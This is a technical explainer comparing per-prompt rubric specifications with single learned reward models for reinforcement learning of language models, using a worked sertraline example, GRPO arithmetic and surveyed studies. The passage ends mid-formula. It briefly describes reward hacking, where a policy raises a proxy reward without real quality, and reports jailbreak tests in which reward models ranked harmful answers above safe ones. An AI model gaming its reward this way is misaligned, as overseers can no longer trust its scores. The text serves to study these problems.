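# Per-Prompt Reward Specifications and Single Learned Reward Models

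## Two ways to score open-ended answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and changes slightly so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use this method late in training, when a model can already write fluent text, to make its answers more correct or useful. The training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high reward, even if the developers didn't intend it.

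For open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing essays, the reward usually comes from one of two sources. A developer can train a reward model, a network that learns from many comparisons between answers, and use it to score every answer to every prompt. Or the developer can list what a good answer to each prompt has to do and have a language model check answers against that list.

### The training loop

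Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training as a repeated cycle. The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes completions to the prompts in a training set. A reward model scores these completions, called rollouts, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights. The cycle then repeats with the slightly changed policy.

Scoring has to be automatic because training produces too many rollouts for people to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million answers.

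Checking answers is fairly easy in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek told its model to put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For code, a compiler ran the program against test cases. Such checks need a known answer or a test that someone can write in advance, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that many domains offer neither.

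Medical advice is one kind of open-ended answer. Two doctors can answer the same patient well with different words and emphasis, and no reference text settles which reply is right. An essay has even more good versions. Older automatic measures scored a text by its overlap with a reference answer, and Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they tend to agree poorly with human preferences because good answers can differ so much. Code can still check some parts of an open-ended answer. A few lines can count the words in a reply about medicine or look for a forbidden phrase, but they can't check whether the advice is safe.

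### One patient, two scores

Suppose a patient writes: "I have taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for eight months and I feel fine. Can I stop?" The policy produces several rollouts. Answer A is warm and well organised. It tells the patient not to stop suddenly and to see the prescriber first, and adds vaguely that it is best to take things slowly. Answer B is drier. It gives the same warning, explains that the dose usually comes down in steps, lists dizziness and poor sleep among the possible withdrawal symptoms, and mentions getting help if the patient's mood drops, without making clear when that becomes urgent. (The answers and all the scores below are invented for illustration.)

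A single reward model returns 2.3 for A and 1.1 for B. *RRC* (2026) explains that this kind of model takes the prompt and the answer together as input, and a final layer turns its internal representation of them into one number. Developers commonly train such models on pairs of answers with a formula that rewards the network for scoring the preferred answer higher. Liu and colleagues stress that this formula constrains only the differences between scores. The scores therefore have no natural scale and no maximum. They rank A above B but don't show whether the warmth, the layout or the content made the difference.

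A per-prompt specification gives a verdict on each of several named criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to stop suddenly and to speak to the prescriber first | 4 | yes | yes |
| Explains that the dose usually comes down in steps | 2 | part | yes |
| Names common withdrawal symptoms | 2 | no | yes |
| Makes clear which signs call for urgent help | 2 | no | part |
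| **Weighted score** | | **0.5** | **0.9** |

The arithmetic follows *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A language model, called the judge, gives a verdict on each criterion. A "yes" counts as 1, a "part" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0, and the score is the weighted average. The list of criteria is called a rubric, a term from educational testing. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that the criteria in a rubric for language models should be explicit, have a clear structure, divide quality into separate units, and allow someone else to repeat the check. A specification is the rubric together with any executable checks, such as a word limit. Weng and colleagues write it from the prompt alone, before the policy has produced any answers, and apply it unchanged to every rollout for that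 prompt.

The two methods give conflicting results on the patient's question, and the example doesn't show which is right. The reward model may have learned to favor polished writing. But a worried patient may also be more likely to follow kindly worded advice, and the rubric has no criterion for kindness. Each score is a proxy reward, meaning that the policy trains on it in place of the quality it is supposed to measure. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in one training stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises but real quality does not.

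### From scores to an update

The optimiser does not use these scores as they stand. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for a rollout's advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes the policy towards that rollout or away from it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

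Add two weaker answers to the patient. C gives the warning and nothing else, and D merely suggests mentioning the matter to a doctor at some point. With four rollouts the sums look like this:

| Rollout | Reward model | Minus mean (1.0) | Divided by st. dev. (0.87) | Specification | Minus mean (0.5) | Divided by st. dev. (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | +1.3 | +1.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
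| B | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.12 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| C | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.35 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| D | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.27 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

Both methods push the policy away from D. With the reward model, the policy learns to write more like A and learns almost nothing from B. With the specification, it learns to write like B instead, and A has no effect, even though it is a decent answer.

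Because the group's mean is subtracted from each score, adding ten to every score in a group would not change the advantages, so scores need not be comparable across prompts. This helps both methods, since it doesn't matter that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary or that 0.5 means something different on a strict rubric than on a lenient one. The scores only need to distinguish between answers to the same prompt. If all four rollouts satisfy every criterion, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

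The division is more doubtful. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified it as the source of a "question-level difficulty bias". *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the problem with eight rollouts, of which seven pass and one fails. The failure gets an advantage of about −2.6, whereas in an even split every rollout gets plus or minus 1. Prompts that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails therefore get more weight than those it passes about half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, a small improvement on a prompt with pass rate *p* is weighted in proportion to 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)), which is lowest at one half and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Without the division, the weight is the same at every pass rate.

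Graded scores cause a related problem. If four answers score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the best and worst have advantages of plus and minus 1.41 after division. These are nearly as large as anything in the table above, though a gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge's scores. Weng and colleagues skip the division when they train on their specifications. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Moonshot AI, describes an update that also subtracts the group mean without dividing.

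### Where the standard sits

People often describe the choice as one between a general reward and a specific one, or between an opaque reward and a readable one. These are separate questions. One is whether the standard exists as text that a person can read, or only in the weights of a network. The other is whether a single standard serves all prompts or each prompt gets its own. Crossing them gives four designs:

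| | One standard for all prompts | A standard made for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **In a network's weights** | Single reward model | Generative reward model |
| **In writing** | Shared rubric or constitution | Per-prompt specification |

A shared rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt, or to every prompt of one kind. A constitution sets out broader principles, such as honesty or avoiding harm, which a model uses to judge a particular answer. In the patient's case, a person could read either one, but neither would mention withdrawal symptoms unless its writers had thought of antidepressants.

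The generative reward model is the hardest of the four to classify because it writes text before it scores, often a critique and sometimes a list of criteria, which can look like a written standard. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, NVIDIA's model reads two answers to a request, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The model writes this text during scoring, after the answers exist, and what it writes depends on its training. It can stress safety in one critique and tone in the next. A specification fixed before training cannot change in this way, so the two belong in different cells even when their criteria are similar.

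The categories overlap. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, with a constitution being a distribution over criteria and a rubric being that distribution conditioned on the prompt. A rubric for all medical questions falls between the two. Even a single reward model may in effect apply different standards to a poem and a dosage question, since it takes the prompt as input along with the answer. It is "one standard" only in that the same weights score every answer and nobody has stated how the standard varies. Moonshot AI combines approaches by giving its generative reward models several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task.

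Some leading developers have stopped using scalar reward models, which return only a number. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model instead to score tasks that rules cannot check. The system in *GLM-5* (2026), however, still combines rule-based rewards, trained outcome reward models and generative reward models, on the grounds that each has weaknesses the others can offset. Its generative models, for instance, are harder to exploit but give more variable scores.

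### What the judge brings with it

A reward based on written criteria still depends on learned values, because the judge that applies the criteria is a trained language model. Its sense of what counts as explaining something comes from its own training data. In the example, answer A got a "part" for "explains that the dose usually comes down in steps", though it only advises taking things slowly. A stricter judge would give it a "no", lowering A's score from 0.5 to 0.4. Wolfe lists known biases of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for answers they wrote themselves.

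The choice of judge can change scores a lot. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), policies trained with rubrics on medical questions scored between 24 and 28 on one measure when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, and between 68 and 71 when Doubao-lite was. The ranking of training methods also changed. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every rubric-trained policy scored below the policies trained with a rival method called OPSD, which scored 41 to 43. Under Doubao-lite, every rubric-trained policy scored above them.

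Learned values also enter earlier, when a model writes the specification. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write their rubrics and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, judge the answers, so GPT-5's training shaped which criteria appear and Qwen's shaped how strictly they apply. The judge also gives a separate score for overall quality without any rubric, because criteria checked one at a time can miss how an answer works as a whole. Part of the reward therefore still depends on an unwritten standard. A per-prompt specification breaks one large hidden judgment into many small ones, most of which are paired with a readable question.

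Whether that is worth having depends on several things that experiments can test. The most direct is which reward trains the better policy. A reward should also give similar answers similar scores, and an outsider should be able to find out what it favours. It has to withstand a policy that will find any weakness over millions of rollouts. Its values may change when developers retrain the reward model, rewrite the criteria or replace the judge. The methods also need different amounts of computation and data. If the judge checks each criterion separately, 16 answers to the patient's question need 64 verdicts, while a single reward model needs only 16 scores but must first learn from a large collection of preferences.

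## Training one reward model for all prompts

The single reward model gave the two answers about sertraline scores of 2.3 and 1.1. It learned to score answers by training on comparisons between other answers, so nobody specified these two scores by hand.

### From comparisons to scores

The developer collects prompts and gets two answers to each, usually from language models. An annotator, either a person or another model, picks the better answer. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

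The developer then looks for scores that would explain these choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers the first answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = first score − second score

This is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The reward model scored answer A 1.2 above answer B, so it predicts that about 77% of annotators would choose A.

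An untrained network makes poor predictions of this kind. Training improves them by reducing a loss, averaged over all the records:

loss = −log P(annotator prefers the chosen answer)

Suppose the network scores A 1.1 above B. The loss is 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. This is 0.25 if the annotator chose A and 0.75 if the annotator chose B, so less probable choices have a larger effect on the network.

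Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 75 choose A. The gap settles at 1.1, where 75 pulls of 0.25 in one direction cancel 25 pulls of 0.75 in the other. It therefore reflects how often people choose A, but not how much they care. The gap would still be 1.1 if 75 people slightly preferred A and 25 badly needed B.

A network rarely receives the same prompt and answer twice, so it has to generalise from similar pairs. This lets one model score answers to prompts that no annotator has read, but the generalisation can fail. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that many scalar reward models become less reliable when prompts differ in subject or difficulty from the training data, or when the answers have a different format.

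### An open example

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and explains in unusual detail how they were made. Skywork AI built them from Llama and Qwen language models, whose biases may carry over, and trained them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

The team spent most of its effort on the data, gathering 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and more than 95% were in English. About 40% of the prompts sought information, 33% concerned code and 11% asked for advice, like the sertraline patient's.

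In the first stage of curation, fewer than 20 annotators labelled pairs by hand, and language models labelled more pairs using similar hand-labelled ones as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the hand-labelled ones. For each mistake, they searched the pool for up to eight similar pairs and had the language models label those too. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

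The second stage needed no human labour. The team trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and used it to check the existing labels on the remaining pairs. The team kept a pair if its label matched the output of this model and also that of either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

In tests on an earlier version of the data, a model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. With curated data, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

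Training used conversations of up to 16,000 tokens, in batches of 10,240 pairs, on 64 processors. The best model in the main series averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Most of these benchmarks measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. Policies trained against the new model also did better than those trained against older Skywork models.

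Two of the detailed results bear on the choice between reward designs. One benchmark includes hard cases in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, which was the suspicion about answer A. The earlier 70-billion-parameter model got 54% of these right and the new one 86.5%, so a single reward model need not favor style over quality, although a fixed test is less demanding than a policy that is training against the model. The new model's lowest score was 66.2, for judging whether an answer follows precise instructions, some of which code could check instead. It scored 96.7 on safety.

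Liu, Zeng and colleagues also relied on something close to a per-prompt specification. Before annotators looked at a pair, a language model wrote down the qualities that the user would want and a guideline for choosing between the two answers. The team tested how much this helped in a small experiment, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What annotators had in front of them | Score after training on their labels |
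|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with the written notes | 72.1 |
| The same, with search engines and other tools as well | 74.2 |

The notes improved the labels, and the tools improved them more. But the reward model trains only on the conversation, the answers and the label, not the notes, so no one can recover the guideline behind a score from the finished model. The notes also differ from the specifications of Weng and colleagues because the language model wrote the notes after seeing both answers.

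The team prioritized pairs with a clear winner. About three quarters of the pairs counted as objective, and a similar share as uncontroversial. When annotators couldn't tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair. In early experiments that mixed opposite preferences, the reward models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format, although the team considers this under-studied. The team accepts that one reward model may not capture the full variety of what people want.

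### Prompts that leave the standard open

Discarding unclear pairs makes training cleaner, but users still write unclear prompts. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. GPT-4o labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, and some queries got more than one label. One of their examples is "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but be unacceptable for someone with certain health conditions.

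An annotator who gets such a prompt has to assume something about the person asking, and different annotators assume different things. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which two people agreed on the better of two answers only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If every pair of answers split annotators in the same proportion, 65% agreement would correspond to a split of about 77 to 23, the same split the reward model predicts for answers A and B.

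Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or taste, but some comes from the missing facts. Malaviya and colleagues added short follow-up exchanges to the queries, such as a question about high blood pressure and the user's reply. With this context, human judges agreed with the majority verdict 3 to 9 percentage points more often, though the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of language models compared. Language-model judges gained 3 to 11 points, all significant. Both kinds of judge also gave fewer reasons based on surface features such as style.

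Context could even reverse the result. Model judges that saw only the query preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. When they also saw the context, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%, although the answers had not changed. The reversal did not occur with human judges, who favoured Gemini in both conditions.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A single reward model must turn these conflicting votes into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which ranking it produces. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income, the instructions the annotator followed, or a lapse of attention.

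They proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against each of the other answers. The proof uses the balance of forces described above. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, training stops when each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a network that can give any score to any answer.

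Borda counts can produce odd results. Suppose that 60% of annotators like the warmth of answer A and prefer it to B, while 40% prefer B for its detail. With only these two answers in the data, A scores 0.41 higher. Now add a clumsier copy of B. Everyone ranks the copy just below B, and nobody changes their mind about A:

| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against the copy | Average | Fitted score |
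|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| **Copy of B** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B now scores about 0.3 higher than A. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. So the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers are in the training data.

Borda counts also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users are well off and each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain ten. The average student gains 1.2 units. But four out of five users prefer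 answers without the information, so the reward model scores those answers higher and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model usually still ranks answers in order of average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that no method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone, however many it has. A developer who wants them has to collect other information, such as the strength of each preference or the context behind it. Giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

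Sometimes developers have the context and throw it away. Anthropic published a set of comparisons in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the whole set does not know which question an annotator was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

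| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. The mixed model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases, probably because a harmful answer that does what the user asked looks more helpful than a refusal.

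Their remedy keeps a single model but has it output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates that annotators were judging by different standards. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of this range, the better of their two versions ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. Ranking this way makes the reward more cautious where standards conflict, but it doesn't identify those standards.

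### Guessing the context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues propose first deciding what context the prompt comes from and then judging the answers for that context. They show how mistakes in each step contribute to the final error.

Let *z* stand for a possible context, such as "the asker is an expert". A share *p*(*z*) of the people who send this prompt are in context *z*, and for them one answer is better than the other by *d*(*z*). The reward model works with its own estimates of these quantities, *p̂*(*z*) and *d̂*(*z*). Averaging over contexts gives:

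true gap = Σ *p*(*z*) *d*(*z*)

estimated gap = Σ *p̂*(*z*) *d̂*(*z*)

Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract Σ *p*(*z*) *d̂*(*z*):

true gap − estimated gap = Σ *p*(*z*) [*d*(*z*) − *d̂*(*z*)] + Σ *d̂*(*z*) [*p*(*z*) − *p̂*(*z*)]

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so:

|error| ≤ Σ *p*(*z*) |*d*(*z*) − *d̂*(*z*)| + Σ |*d̂*(*z*)| |*p*(*z*) − *p̂*(*z*)|

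The sum on the left is the error in judging the answers once the context is known, and the one on the right is the error in guessing the context.

The prompt "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" can have a technical answer or a plain one. Suppose experts prefer the technical answer by 2, novices prefer the plain answer by 1, and 30% of askers are experts. The true average gap is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, slightly in favour of the plain answer. A reward model that predicts each group's preferences perfectly, but weights the groups as if half the askers were experts, would give a gap of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 and score the technical answer higher.

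The error is 0.6. The bound is also 0.6, since its judging part is zero and its guessing part is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6. The error reaches the bound because the two groups prefer opposite answers, so the mistakes add up. If novices also preferred the technical answer, by 1, the true gap would be 1.3 and the estimate 1.5. The model would then pick the right answer with an error of only 0.2, though the bound would still be 0.6. A wrong guess about the context causes the largest errors where the context reverses the preference.

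A model that uses the correct share of experts can still pick the wrong answer if it misestimates how strongly they prefer the technical one. This happens if it estimates that they prefer the technical answer by 3, which gives a gap of +0.2.

In an ordinary reward model, the guess about context is implicit and depends partly on who labelled the data. If half the annotators are experts, the scores reflect that share even when most users are novices. The analysis idealises such a model by treating its score as an average over contexts, which Bradley–Terry training does not generally produce, as the Borda result shows. In the antibiotics example, training on an even mix of experts and novices would give a gap of about +0.3 rather than +0.5, but the sign would still be wrong.

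The bound also has two extreme cases. If nobody states any context, there is none to guess wrongly, and all the error comes from judging answers to an ambiguous prompt. If the context instead states the best reply in full, judging becomes trivial, but choosing the context is as hard as answering the prompt.

A per-prompt specification can come close to this second extreme. A rubric for the sertraline question might require steps down in dose, or it might specify every sentence of the reply. Writing the second kind of rubric means writing the answer itself, and the developer could then train the policy to copy that answer. Such a rubric would also give low scores to good replies that differ from it. A specification is most useful when it states what the patient needs but not how the reply should provide it.

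Pitis and colleagues expected a smooth trade-off between the extremes, and their experiments give some support. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers for which one context favours one answer and another context favours the other. They then gave a reward model contexts of different kinds and measured how often it picked the right answer:

| Context added to the prompt | Ordinary reward model | Same model after training with contexts |
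|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| A short criterion | 87% | 99% |
| A scenario describing the asker's situation | 75% | 96% |
| One user profile for all prompts | 71% | 80% |

Judgments get easier as the context becomes more specific. The figures for criteria are high partly because the researchers built the set so that context would determine the correct judgment. But the table also shows that a single reward model can apply a written standard if its input includes that standard.

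A model may also fail to follow the instructions in its prompt. In another test, Pitis and colleagues told judge models to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher. A judge that followed these instructions would mostly contradict the original preferences. On one set of pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with those preferences 87% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4 Turbo. These models date from 2024, and later ones may follow such instructions better.

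### Designing rewards one case at a time

The idea that narrow cases are easier to specify is older than rubrics for language models. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested it in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* with people who set rewards for robots. Each participant used both joint design, looking for one reward that worked in all the training environments, and independent design, setting a separate reward for each environment.

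In one experiment, 30 participants adjusted sliders that set the value of different terrains, so that a simulated robot would take a given route across a grid. In another, 60 participants did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. The researchers measured quality by regret, which is how far the robot's behaviour in new environments fell short of the best possible. On average across the experiments, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants found it easier.

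The researchers combined the separate rewards with a statistical method that might have caused the improvement by itself. To test this, they applied a version of the same method to the jointly designed rewards, and independent design still had significantly lower regret.

In a follow-up study with 80 participants, the researchers found that the advantage of independent design depended on how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. Independent design did better when environments contained three or four terrains. It was about level with joint design when they contained all five, because participants then had to weigh them all against one another each time, and when they contained only two, because the trade-offs were trivial. In another follow-up, the time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although independent design had lower regret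 in all four cases.

By analogy, a per-prompt specification should help most when each prompt raises only a few of the many considerations that matter overall. The sertraline question involves withdrawal and urgent symptoms but not code style or the pacing of a story. The analogy is loose because participants saw the route the robot was supposed to take and only had to find numbers that produced it. Someone writing a rubric for a patient's question must also decide what a good answer is.

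Ratner and colleagues treated each separate reward as evidence about a single underlying reward. They assumed that a participant's settings would produce good behaviour in the environment the participant chose them for, but not necessarily elsewhere. They then used Bayesian inference to assign a probability to every possible set of weights, and the robot used the average in new environments.

A language model developer could do something similar by writing a specification for each of many prompts, using the specifications to label pairs of answers, and training one reward model on the labels. The guidelines behind Skywork-Reward-V2 are a step toward this. But in the robot experiments, the researchers chose one true reward and hid it from the participants. Experts and novices who ask the same question about antibiotics want different answers, and a single reward model can satisfy both only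 if its input shows who is asking.

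## Writing a specification for each prompt and scoring answers against it

Four invented criteria were enough to specify a good answer to the sertraline question, but a developer who trains on 20,000 prompts needs a real list of criteria for each one, and a rule for turning each column of verdicts into one number.

### Who writes the criteria

Doctors are the obvious choice to write criteria for medical questions. HealthBench, a 2025 test for medical chatbots, contains 5,000 conversations. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria are weighted by clinical importance and cover accuracy, completeness, following instructions, awareness of context and quality of communication.

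HealthBench was designed to test finished models, but its rubrics can also be used to train new ones. Gunjal and colleagues used about 3,500 of its conversations for training and kept 1,000 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, scored 34.8% on the test conversations after training with the clinicians' criteria as the reward. They then repeated the training with criteria written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model that was given a good answer to each prompt before writing. The resulting model scored 35.9%, even though both models were graded by the clinicians' criteria. The second run still relied partly on experts, because clinicians had vetted most of the answers given to o3-mini.

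A model can also learn to write rubrics from experts' preferences. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare pairs of long research reports on more than 5,000 queries, with at least three people judging each pair. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write rubrics. The model earned +1 if its rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if not, with further rewards for valid format and for quality as judged by another model. Its rubrics identified the preferred reports better than generic rubrics or rubrics from a model that had only been given instructions. A single reward model can be trained on the same kind of preference data, but the rubric writer produces criteria that a person can read.

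### What the writer sees

A writer may have only the prompt, as in the method of Weng and colleagues. It may also have a reference answer, or a set of answers to compare. Gunjal and colleagues tested the value of a reference answer on HealthBench, both with and without a rubric:

| | Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 with no rubric | Judge uses a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **No reference answer** | 23.9% | 32.0% |
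| **Reference answer available** | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the left column the judge reads the reference answer, and in the right column only the rubric writer does. Using a rubric written from the prompt alone trained about as good a policy as showing the judge the reference answer, and combining the two added roughly four points. A better rubric writer recovered part of that gain without references. GPT-4o's rubrics led to 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training the policy only to copy the expert answers gave 20.4%.

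The reference also narrows what counts as a good answer. One question in the team's medical data is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference gives a full correction of 780 mEq, followed by a recommendation of about 150 mEq as a safer start. The rubric awards 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq, so an answer with a different but defensible starting dose loses those points. Mistakes in the prompt can also get into the rubric. A chemistry question in the science data is about "immulcifiers", probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric awards 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers change solubility, and an answer that only pointed out the error would not earn them.

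Sample answers are another source of guidance. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured how often a judge picked the better of two answers. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE contains human choices between chatbots' replies:

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
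|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| The same, after refinement | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The rubrics written from the prompt alone made both judges less accurate, and on JudgeBench they did worse than chance. Ties may be part of the reason, since two answers that both meet every broad criterion get equal scores. Adding sample answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, but in three of the four columns the judge still did slightly better with no rubric.

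Other models have written much better rubrics from the prompt alone. In *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt gave 60.9% accuracy on JudgeBench, and those from the newer GLM-5.1 gave 78.7%. The paper used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and counted a tie as half right. Shen and colleagues' warning therefore applies to some models far more than others.

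A language model can also write criteria by working out why people preferred one answer to another. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a prompt with preferred and rejected answers and asked for criteria that explain the preference. The model had to separate hard rules, which the prompt states outright, from principles, such as sound reasoning. In one example, a user wants a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The paragraph limit is a hard rule and original phrasing is a principle. Two older judge models chose a longer answer that broke the limit, but the judge that used the rubric rejected it.

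*OpenRubrics* used the collected rubrics to train a small model (8 billion parameters) that, once trained, writes criteria from the prompt alone, without answers to contrast. Paired with a trained judge of the same size, it averaged 70.1% on tests of picking the better answer. The base model, without this training, averaged 57.7% when instructed to do both jobs.

Criteria written by contrasting answers reflect whatever determined the preferences between those answers. For its science and medical prompts, the team ranked answers with two existing reward models, one of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so the criteria for those prompts partly describe what single learned reward models already scored highly.

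### When the criteria are written

Like Weng and colleagues, Gunjal and colleagues write each rubric before training and keep it fixed. A person can inspect the criteria before the run starts, and the developer has to produce them only once. Some generative reward models instead write criteria during scoring, so the criteria can be tailored to what the policy has just produced.

A fixed rubric can stop distinguishing between answers as the policy improves. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the data and policy, got the same verdict for every rollout in a group. In a plain weighted sum, such a criterion has no effect on the update. Rewriting the criteria would restore some of the differences between scores, but scores from late in training would then not be comparable with those from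 the start.

A developer can instead leave the rubrics unchanged and filter the prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each prompt from the untrained policy and kept the prompt only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. This left 9,551 of 38,870 prompts in one of their three datasets.

### What makes a criterion usable

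Suppose the sertraline rubric contained the criterion "explains tapering and names withdrawal symptoms". A judge could not clearly pass or fail an answer that does only one of these, so the criterion should be split in two. "Gives safe advice" is also flawed, because the judge has to know what is safe, and the rubric was supposed to supply that knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues ask for criteria that a judge can check in isolation without outside expertise. "Is written in English" is easy to check but useless, because every rollout will pass.

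Overlap is harder to notice. "Says the dose should come down in steps" and "advises a gradual reduction" look like two criteria but count one fact twice. Shen and colleagues show why this matters with a bound on how often a weighted vote of criteria picks the wrong answer:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × (Σ *w*ₖ*μ*ₖ)² ÷ *V*)

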